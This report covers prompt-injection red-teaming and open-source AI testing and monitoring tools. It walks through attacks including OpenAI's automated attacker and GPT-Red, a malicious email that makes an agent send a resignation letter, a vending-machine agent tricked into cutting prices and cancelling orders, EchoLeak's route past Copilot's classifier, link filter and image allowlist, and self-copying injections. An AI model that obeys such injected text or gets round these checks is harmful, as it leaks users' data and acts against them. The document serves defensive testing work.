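In Google's tests of eight defences, adaptive searches did worse than the older attacks in eight of 24 comparisons. The researchers suspect that some defences gave the search poor feedback while remaining vulnerable. Testers should therefore run both kinds of attack and shouldn't treat a failed search as proof of safety.

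### OpenAI's attacker for the Atlas browser

In October 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a browser whose assistant can click and type for the user. Fortune (2025) reported that people soon demonstrated prompt injections against it, including one that hid "copy to clipboard" actions in a page's buttons. Two months later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described a language model the company had trained to find such attacks before others do.

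The attacking model proposes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which predicts how the browser agent would respond. The simulator returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker revises the injection and tries again, several times if necessary, before submitting a final version. Reinforcement learning then rewards the attacker for success. OpenAI's attacker should learn faster than outsiders because it can read the agent's private reasoning and they cannot.

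In one attack that OpenAI's automated attacker found, the user's inbox contains a malicious email. When the user asks for an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email and sends the chief executive a resignation letter instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacker and released it to all Atlas users. The company also used records of successful attacks to improve its monitoring and the safety instructions in the agent's prompt.

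After the update, the agent recognised the resignation attack and warned the user. This result is weak evidence about how the agent handles other attacks. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says AI browsers may always be vulnerable to prompt injection attacks* reports that a spokesperson declined to say whether the update had measurably reduced successful injections. In June 2026, outside researchers still bypassed the guardrails of several AI browsers, including Atlas (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*).

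OpenAI trained GPT-Red, the successor to this attacker, by self-play, in which the attacker and the models it attacks learn at the same time (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*). GPT-Red earns a reward when an injection works. The defending models earn one when they resist the injection and still finish the user's task, so they gain nothing by refusing everything. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's injections to train GPT-5.6.

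OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), a post from July, reports that one class of attack, which imitates the model's own reasoning, succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI retested several generations of models on this class, as a regression suite should do with old attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol also failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's "direct" injections. The post doesn't define "direct", but the term usually means attacks typed by the user.

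The 0.05% figure is impressive, but GPT-5.6 had already trained on attacks from GPT-Red, the attacker used in the test. A harder test would resume GPT-Red's training with GPT-5.6 as its target and then measure the rate again. OpenAI's post does not report such a test.

GPT-Red successfully attacked a system it had not trained on, an AI agent running a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It practised on a simulated copy, then got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order something worth over $100 to sell at that price, and cancel another customer's order. The simulation was evidently realistic enough for the attacks to work outside it.

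### Seven thousand attacks, but how many different ones?

An automated attack tool may produce thousands of rewordings of one trick. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) describes how researchers used two published attack tools on the same small model. One tool produced 7,132 successful attacks and the other 4,282. The researchers retrained a copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with three attacks that were not used in the retraining.

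The copy trained on more attacks did worse in three of the four set-ups. In its worst result, attackers hijacked 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the other copy. That gap alone could be chance. The researchers attribute the weaker defence partly to repetition among the attacks. Both tools had checks meant to force variety, but these measured differences in wording, and one tool could satisfy its check by changing capital letters.

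*PIPETTE* (2026), the paper behind this experiment, sorts attacks by technique instead and gives the attacker an extra reward for using a new one. It also trains the agent to check, before each action, whether the action serves the user's request. After training, fixed attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average. Attackers that revised their injections about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks. The researchers had chosen these tasks because simple attacks worked on them before training. This is a good result, but the models were far smaller than those in commercial assistants.

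OpenAI argues that self-play forces GPT-Red to find more varied attacks as the defenders improve. This claim is plausible, but a count of distinct techniques would be better evidence for it than a success rate.

### EchoLeak and the limits of a model-only test

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found that they could use a single email to steal information from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Teams and other Office programs. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs how the attack got past three safeguards.

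The email's hidden instructions read like an ordinary business request, so Microsoft's injection classifier let them through. Later, when the employee asked Copilot about something confidential, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal files. It followed the instructions and put the confidential details into a web address in its answer. Microsoft's software removed outside links from answers, but it did not detect links written this way. The address pointed to an image, which the employee's program loaded automatically. A browser rule allowed images only from approved sites, but an approved Microsoft Teams service would fetch other addresses on request, and it passed the details to the attacker.

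A test of the model alone would probably have missed this leak, because it occurred when other software displayed the answer Copilot wrote. Google's test, for instance, counts an attack as successful only when the model issues a command that sends out private data. Copilot issued no such command and could not send email by itself. To find the fault, testers had to send a real email into the whole product and watch what left the network.

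Microsoft rated the fault 9.3 out of 10 for severity, according to TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*. The company deployed a fix on its own servers in May, four months after the report, and saw no evidence that anyone had used the attack on customers.

### What permissions and confirmation steps can limit

Willison (2025) attributes EchoLeak to a combination he calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these prevents the theft even if the model follows the attacker's instructions. For example, Copilot could ignore outside email when it answers questions about internal files, but an employee could then no longer ask it to compare a customer's email with a contract. Blocking outside images restricts users much less.

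Browser agents have all three by design. Since 1995 browsers have enforced a rule that stops one website from reading another's data, but an agent that works across the user's accounts can read both. University of Washington researchers tested seven AI browsers in early 2026 and found that in four, an injection on one page could expose data from another site (Darinor, *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent*, 2026). OpenAI recommends using Atlas in logged-out mode when a task doesn't need the user's accounts, which leaves an attacker much less to steal.

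Atlas also asks for confirmation before consequential actions such as making purchases and sending emails. A user who reads the request will notice that the out-of-office reply has become a resignation letter. But confirmation works only for actions that engineers thought to include, and nobody would have included loading an image. People also stop reading the requests. If an assistant asks 40 times a day and one request in 10,000 is malicious, the user will approve harmless requests for about 250 days, on average, before a malicious one appears.

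Engineers can also use ordinary software to check a model's output before it is sent. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine defences against an adaptive attacker trying to extract secrets. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while application code that checked the model's output prevented leaks in all 15,000 attacks. Protecting a few known secrets is relatively easy, though, because a program can search for them. Copilot's link filter also checked output, but it failed because it did not cover every format.

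### What human red teams find

In OpenAI's replica of a public attack contest, GPT-Red broke GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human testers broke it in 13%. The scenarios were new to GPT-Red, so it had not just memorised them. OpenAI's post doesn't give the time or number of attempts each side had. Someone had also already set the goals and decided where an attacker could place text. Under those conditions, software has a large advantage because it can try thousands of variations.

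Human testers are more useful when nobody has defined the problem yet. Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 AI products by October 2024. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) recommend starting with the harm an attacker could cause and working backwards. In one operation, testers used injections in less common languages to discover a product's internal functions. A second injection made the product write a script that called those functions, and running the script extracted private data. The testers wrote all the injections by hand, and their plan depended on understanding how the product's parts worked together.

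In another case, the flaw was in an outdated component of a video-processing application, not in the model. A malicious video file could exploit the component to reach internal systems, and searching for prompts that trick the model would not have found this flaw.

Microsoft's team relies heavily on automation, mainly through its own software package, PyRIT. Software can repeat an attack many times to estimate its success rate, generate variations and score simple results. Bullwinkel and colleagues found automated scoring less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine, and they also want people to judge how a chatbot treats a user in distress. It makes sense for people to look for new kinds of attack and for software to explore each kind thoroughly and retest it after every update.

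### What developers concede, and the position in late 2026

None of these companies expects testing to eliminate prompt injection. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that the problem is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it to scams aimed at people. Google's team said that training models on attacks is necessary but not enough, because nobody can list every possible attack. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model given untrusted text "will produce arbitrary output". Tech Digest reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has advised organisations to focus on reducing the impact of attacks.

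Up to 2025, Google saw no trend of more capable models resisting attacks better, and found that models which followed instructions better were sometimes easier to attack. Models have become more resistant since then, at least partly because developers deliberately trained them to be. In July 2026, four research teams successfully attacked AI agents within ten days, and their targets included Claude for Chrome (Constantin, 2026, *AI agent security*).

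According to OpenAI's October 2026 figures, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, which are hidden in outside content (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). About one indirect attack in 35 still worked. The test may use harder attacks than most users will encounter, but at that rate an attacker who makes 24 independent attempts has an even chance of succeeding at least once.

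GPT-Red has also found injections that copy themselves. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that hijacked agents in OpenAI's simulations copied an injection into their own emails and files, where other agents could read it. OpenAI saw no effect outside the simulations. Whether such an attack spreads depends on the average number of new agents that each hijacked agent infects,

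$$R = nq,$$

where $n$ is the number of other agents that receive the injection and $q$ is the share that obey it. The attack spreads if $R$ is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. If we borrow GPT-6 Sol's failure rate of 2.87% for $q$, an agent that can email 50 others gives an $R$ of about 1.4, while a limit of ten emails brings it down to about 0.3.

OpenAI plans to train future models against self-copying attacks, which would lower $q$. Outside commentators also recommend restricting which agents may send email or write to shared files, which would lower $n$ even when the model doesn't recognise the attack.

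## Open-source tools for testing and monitoring

Most companies that offer an assistant use a supplier's model and control only the software around it, so they can't retrain the model when a prompt injection gets through, as Google and OpenAI can. Free tools can do much of the work that doesn't require retraining, but the company still has to decide what counts as a bad answer.

In an invented example, an electricity company runs a customer assistant that serves ten million people and has 100,000 conversations a day about bills, meters and payment plans. Some customers depend on medical equipment at home, such as an oxygen machine. If one of them is worried about losing power, the assistant must give them an emergency phone number. The company's engineers can edit the system prompt, the harness and the documents the assistant looks up, but not the model's weights.

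### Attacking the assistant

Microsoft's PyRIT builds an attack from interchangeable parts. A tester writes a goal, such as getting the assistant to reveal another customer's address. A converter disguises the request, for instance by translating or encoding it, and a scorer evaluates the assistant's reply. In more complex setups, an attacking model continues for several turns, using each reply to generate the next attempt.

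NVIDIA's garak works like a virus scanner. It sends the chatbot a library of known attacks and runs a detector on each reply. This is a quick first check, but fixed attacks make a defence look stronger than it is, as Google found with Gemini. With promptfoo, engineers list prompts, inputs and pass conditions in a file, then compare versions of the assistant side by side. It also generates attacks. Its founders, Webster and D'Angelo, report in *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI* that 130,000 developers use it each month.

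Two such tools can give very different attack success rates for the same assistant because they send different attacks and judge the replies differently. Suppose the assistant writes, "I can't share addresses, but the account at 14 Mill Lane is in arrears." A detector that searches for "I can't" will count this as a refusal, while a grader that reads the whole sentence will probably count it as a leak. To check which scorer is more accurate, engineers can have people label 200 replies and run both scorers on them. If both scorers match the labels, the remaining difference comes from the attacks.

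None of this is likely to expose a missing emergency number, since the customer in that conversation isn't attacking anything.

### Running tests, and a prompt improvement that backfired

*Inspect*, a free framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute, runs tests of any kind. Each test has three parts. A dataset holds the inputs, each with a correct answer or guidance for grading. A solver gets a response from the model, in one step or many. A scorer then judges the response, either by comparing text or by using a grader. Inspect also logs every run, so engineers can read the failures as well as count them.

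The UK AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* reports that Inspect has more than 200 ready-made tests. They cover subjects like coding, reasoning and general knowledge, which the model's supplier has probably tested already. The electricity company would have to write its own tests about payment plans and oxygen machines. It would also need somewhere to run them and a way to control their cost. The Institute says most teams build this infrastructure from scratch.

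A small trial shows why the company should run its tests after every prompt edit. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) gave two small open models, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, three tasks of 30 cases each. The models had to extract data in a strict format, answer questions from supplied documents with citations, and follow instructions on matters such as length. Commey ran each case once with each of five versions of the prompt. The table leaves out a short instruction-following reminder, which changed little.

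| Cases passed | Original prompt | Generic rules added | Full "improved" prompt | Guidance written to avoid conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, extraction | 4 of 30 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Qwen, answers from documents | 26 of 30 | 9 | 16 | 21 |
| Qwen, instructions | 20 of 30 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| Qwen, all tasks | 50 of 90 | 48 | 65 | 69 |
| Llama, answers from documents | 19 of 30 | 22 | 16 | 16 |

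The generic rules greatly improved Qwen's extraction but made its answers from documents far worse. An engineer who looked only at the total, which fell from 50 to 48, would conclude that the rules made no difference. The full improved prompt is more dangerous in practice, because it raises the total by 15 cases but makes answers from documents much worse, and a customer assistant mostly answers from documents.

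The fall from 26 to 9 is far too large to be chance, but Llama's fall from 19 to 16 could easily be. Both models are much smaller than the ones companies usually rent, and Commey wrote the prompts, the cases and the checks. The checks covered only citation marks and expected words, so some failed answers may have been true. The electricity company therefore can't use the trial to predict how such rules would affect its own model, but the trial is a good reason to set a separate limit for each task.

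### Simulated customers

Unlike a fixed test, Petri, which Anthropic released in 2025, can follow up on what the assistant says. It has an auditor model play the user and talk to the model under test. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, a tester writes a short description of a situation, called a seed. The auditor invents a user from the seed and holds a conversation of up to 30 turns by default, simulating tools where necessary. It can also go back to an earlier point and try a different approach. A judge model then scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on up to 38 built-in dimensions, with reasons that cite particular messages.

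Petri comes with over 170 seeds, including one about flattering a user during a manic episode. The electricity company could write a seed in which a customer mentions an oxygen machine early on, argues about a bill for ten messages, and then asks what happens if he can't pay. The company would have to adapt Petri to use its real system prompt and documents, because Petri's auditor normally makes up the system prompt.

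A related tool, Bloom, focuses on one behaviour and generates many scenarios to test for it. Anthropic used Bloom to test 16 models for four behaviours, including going along with delusions, and built the tests in only a few days. Bloom reports an elicitation rate, the share of conversations that the judge scores at 7 or more. As with other deliberately difficult tests, this rate doesn't predict how often real customers would encounter the behaviour.

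Simulated customers are also not very convincing yet. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* describes an attempt to improve them by letting the auditor use a message generator. Although the generator's messages were hard to distinguish from real ones in WildChat, the audits as a whole became no more realistic.

An add-on called Dish makes the set-up around the model more realistic by testing the model inside a real product, with the product's real system prompt and tools. Meridian Labs' *Petri Dish* lists support for only three products, all coding agents, so a company with a customer assistant would have to build the equivalent itself.

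### Recording what happens to real customers

The company can use Langfuse or Phoenix to monitor production traffic. Both record a trace of every step in each conversation, such as the customer's message, the documents the assistant retrieved and its reply. Engineers should also store the prompt and model versions. Langfuse's *Press & Media* lists prompt management, graders and test datasets among the product's other functions, so staff can score a sample of live conversations and turn the bad ones into tests.

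These traces will contain people's addresses, debts and illnesses. Both tools are free to self-host, so the company can keep the traces on its own servers. But Langfuse charges self-hosting companies for its governance modules, which a company that holds medical details may well need.

### From one complaint to a live alert

Suppose a woman complains that the assistant discussed a payment plan with her father but never gave him the emergency number, even though he had mentioned his oxygen machine. Staff check the trace and find that the assistant had retrieved the right document, which included the number, so the error was in how the model used it. Commey recommends testing retrieval and writing separately for this reason.

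Engineers remove the father's personal details and replay the conversation 50 times. The number is missing from 31 replies. With the previous system prompt, it is missing from two. Somebody recently added a line telling the assistant to answer only the question the customer asked.

To find out how many others are affected, the company needs a grader, and it needs to check that the grader is accurate. A word search finds about 100 conversations a day that mention medical equipment. Two emergency call handlers read all 400 from the last four days and decide that the assistant wrongly left out the number in 100 of them. The grader flags 90 of these 100 and 12 of the other 300. Its recall is therefore 90%, its precision is 88%, and it agrees with the call handlers on 94.5% of the conversations.

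The last figure is flattering. A useless grader that never flagged anything would agree with them 75% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that would occur by chance if each side kept its own overall flag rate:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.945 - 0.6225}{1 - 0.6225} \approx 0.85.$$

A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance and 1 means it is perfect, so this grader is good. For real graders, Commey gives typical correlations with human labels of 0.70 to 0.85, though these figures are approximate, come from earlier studies and vary a lot by task. If engineers rewrite the grader's instructions after seeing its mistakes, they need to test the new version on new labelled conversations, because the old ones will make it look better than it is.

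The word search matters as much as the grader because it avoids most of the base-rate problem that OpenAI faced with mental health emergencies. It also reduces the bill. At Commey's estimate of $10 to $50 per thousand judgements, grading all 100,000 conversations would cost $1,000 to $5,000 a day, compared with $1 to $5 for the 100 that mention equipment.

For the regression test, engineers then write 40 versions of the father's conversation, with different equipment, lengths and wording, and run each five times in Inspect. Software can check whether the phone number appears in the reply, so this test needs no grader. Commey suggests keeping a suite of 50 to 200 cases, small enough to run after every change, so these 40 would fit alongside tests of billing and meter readings.

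The release rule might block a prompt if more than two of the 200 replies omit the number. If the replies were independent, a prompt with a 5% failure rate would pass only about once in 400 attempts. A prompt with a 1% failure rate would be blocked about a third of the time, but this is a minor nuisance because engineers can run more tests before they decide. The rule should also block any edit that makes another task clearly worse, even if the total improves.

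Finally, the grader keeps checking the 100 conversations a day. If the assistant still fails in 4% of them after the fix, the grader will flag about seven a day, including false alarms, compared with about 25 a day during the fault. An alert set at 16 flags a day would go off by chance roughly once every eight months and would almost certainly catch a return of the fault on its first day.

In the literature that Naveed and colleagues reviewed, tools largely automate monitoring, detection and notification, while people do much of the investigation and response. Their classification includes only two automated responses, which are blocking or altering bad output and retraining the model. The electricity company can't retrain a model it rents, and in this case it needed to restore the old prompt and phone the customers who never got the number. It can phone them only because it kept the traces.

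### Summaries that hide the individual customer

The company found this fault because a relative complained. Staff could look for unreported faults by reading conversations at random, but that is slow and intrusive. Anthropic introduced an alternative called Clio in December 2024. A model first summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out identifying details. Software groups similar summaries and discards any group with too few users. A model then gives each remaining group a title, such as "disputes about estimated bills", and staff see the titles and group sizes instead of the conversations.

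Clio can reveal patterns that no single conversation shows. Anthropic used it to find a network of accounts that produced spam for search engines, although no individual request broke its rules.

An outside team can build something similar with a rented model and standard clustering software. The team can't check Anthropic's own findings, because they come from private conversations. It also relies on the summarising model to leave out personal details, so somebody should search a sample of the summaries for names and addresses.

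This protection can delay the discovery of faults. If the company hides groups of fewer than 50 people, a fault that affects 25 customers a day can't appear until the second day. If it summarises only a tenth of its traffic, this takes about 20 days. Even then, the father's conversation might end up under "payment plans", because he mentioned his oxygen machine only once. Engineers could have the model record whether each customer mentioned a health risk, but only if someone has already thought of health risks.

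Pooling results from several products can also help. Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, propose that hospitals monitor abilities such as summarising across every task that uses them. In their hypothetical example, three summarising tools each sometimes leave out information, and only the combined record shows that this happens when the input is too long. Pooling also makes it easier to distinguish a real rise in errors from bad luck. To illustrate with invented numbers, if each tool normally makes one such error a week, a given tool has about an 8% chance of making three or more in a week by bad luck, while the three together have about a 0.4% chance of making nine or more. Kellogg and colleagues have not tested the proposal in a hospital.

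### What the tools still miss

A supplier may change the model without telling its customers. Commey warns about this, as do Kellogg and colleagues, and Anthropic's routing fault showed that answers can get worse even when the weights stay the same. The electricity company can ask for a version of the model that won't change, if the supplier offers one, and rerun its regression suite every night. If the score drops when nobody has edited the prompt, documents or harness, the most likely cause is a change on the supplier's side. A nightly run of a few hundred cases would catch a large change that affects every user, but it would almost certainly miss a fault that affects 0.8% of requests.

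Language differences cause problems at several stages. An English word search for "oxygen" finds nothing in a conversation written in Polish, so the dashboard would show no failures among Polish-speaking customers even if the assistant failed all of them. Even if the company fixed the search, it might not know how well the grader works in Polish. If only 20 of the 400 labelled conversations were in Polish, and five of those were failures, a grader that caught three of the five could have a true recall anywhere from about 15% to 95%. The company would need to label many more Polish conversations to narrow that range.

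Without caching, testing a 300-turn conversation takes nearly 100 times as much processing as testing a 30-turn one. Petri's default limit of 30 turns is therefore understandable, but it is far too low to simulate a case like Allan Brooks's three weeks of conversation with ChatGPT.

Some harms show up only when conversations are compared. If the assistant offered slightly worse payment plans to customers with foreign surnames, each plan might look reasonable to a grader. Testers could find this by running several hundred conversations twice, changing only the surname, and comparing the offers. They could use Inspect to run such a test, but they would first have to suspect the problem.

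### Who maintains the tools in late 2026

Several of these tools have changed hands during the year.

| Tool | Main job | Who is behind it |
|---|---|---|
| PyRIT | Attacks | Microsoft |
| garak | Attacks | NVIDIA |
| promptfoo | Attacks and comparisons | Its founders, who agreed to sell to OpenAI |
| Inspect | Running tests | UK AI Security Institute |
| Petri and Bloom | Simulated users | Meridian Labs, a non-profit |
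| Langfuse | Traces and scoring | ClickHouse, a database company |
| Phoenix | Traces and scoring | Arize, now owned by Dynatrace |

The sale of promptfoo to OpenAI is the most awkward, because companies may use the tool to choose between OpenAI's models and a rival's. OpenAI plans to build the technology into Frontier, its platform for running AI agents in businesses. Webster and D'Angelo promise that promptfoo will remain open source and keep serving its existing users. Anyone can therefore inspect the code for bias, but OpenAI will decide which features its staff work on.

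In May 2026 Anthropic handed development of Petri to Meridian Labs so that people would see its results as neutral. The results could still be biased. Meridian Labs' own example uses Claude models as both auditor and judge of an OpenAI model, and users who want a fair comparison should also try other judges. Petri also runs on Inspect, whose creator, JJ Allaire, founded Meridian Labs, so these tools depend on a fairly small group of people.

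ClickHouse bought Langfuse in January. Deichmann, Klingen and Rawert told users in *Langfuse joins ClickHouse* (2026) that the roadmap would stay the same and that they remained committed to open source and self-hosting. Dynatrace, which sells monitoring software, completed its purchase of Arize in October (Daws, 2026, *Dynatrace completes Arize acquisition for AI observability*). Dynatrace argues that AI engineers and the people who run the servers now use separate tools, so neither group can easily trace a bad answer to its cause, and that the merger will fix this. Anthropic's serving faults showed that the problem is real, but Dynatrace's promise to fix it is still a sales claim.

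Arize is still developing Phoenix and released a new version on 21 November (Arize, 2026). Arize calls Phoenix open source, but Langfuse, a competitor, points out that Phoenix's licence only makes the source code available. The distinction matters mainly to firms that want to sell Phoenix as a hosted service, which the licence forbids. The electricity company could use it freely.

A company can limit its dependence on any of these owners by keeping its test cases, human labels and grader instructions in ordinary files of its own. For example, according to Langfuse's guide for people leaving Phoenix, they can keep most of the code that records their traces but have to recreate their datasets, prompts and graders.
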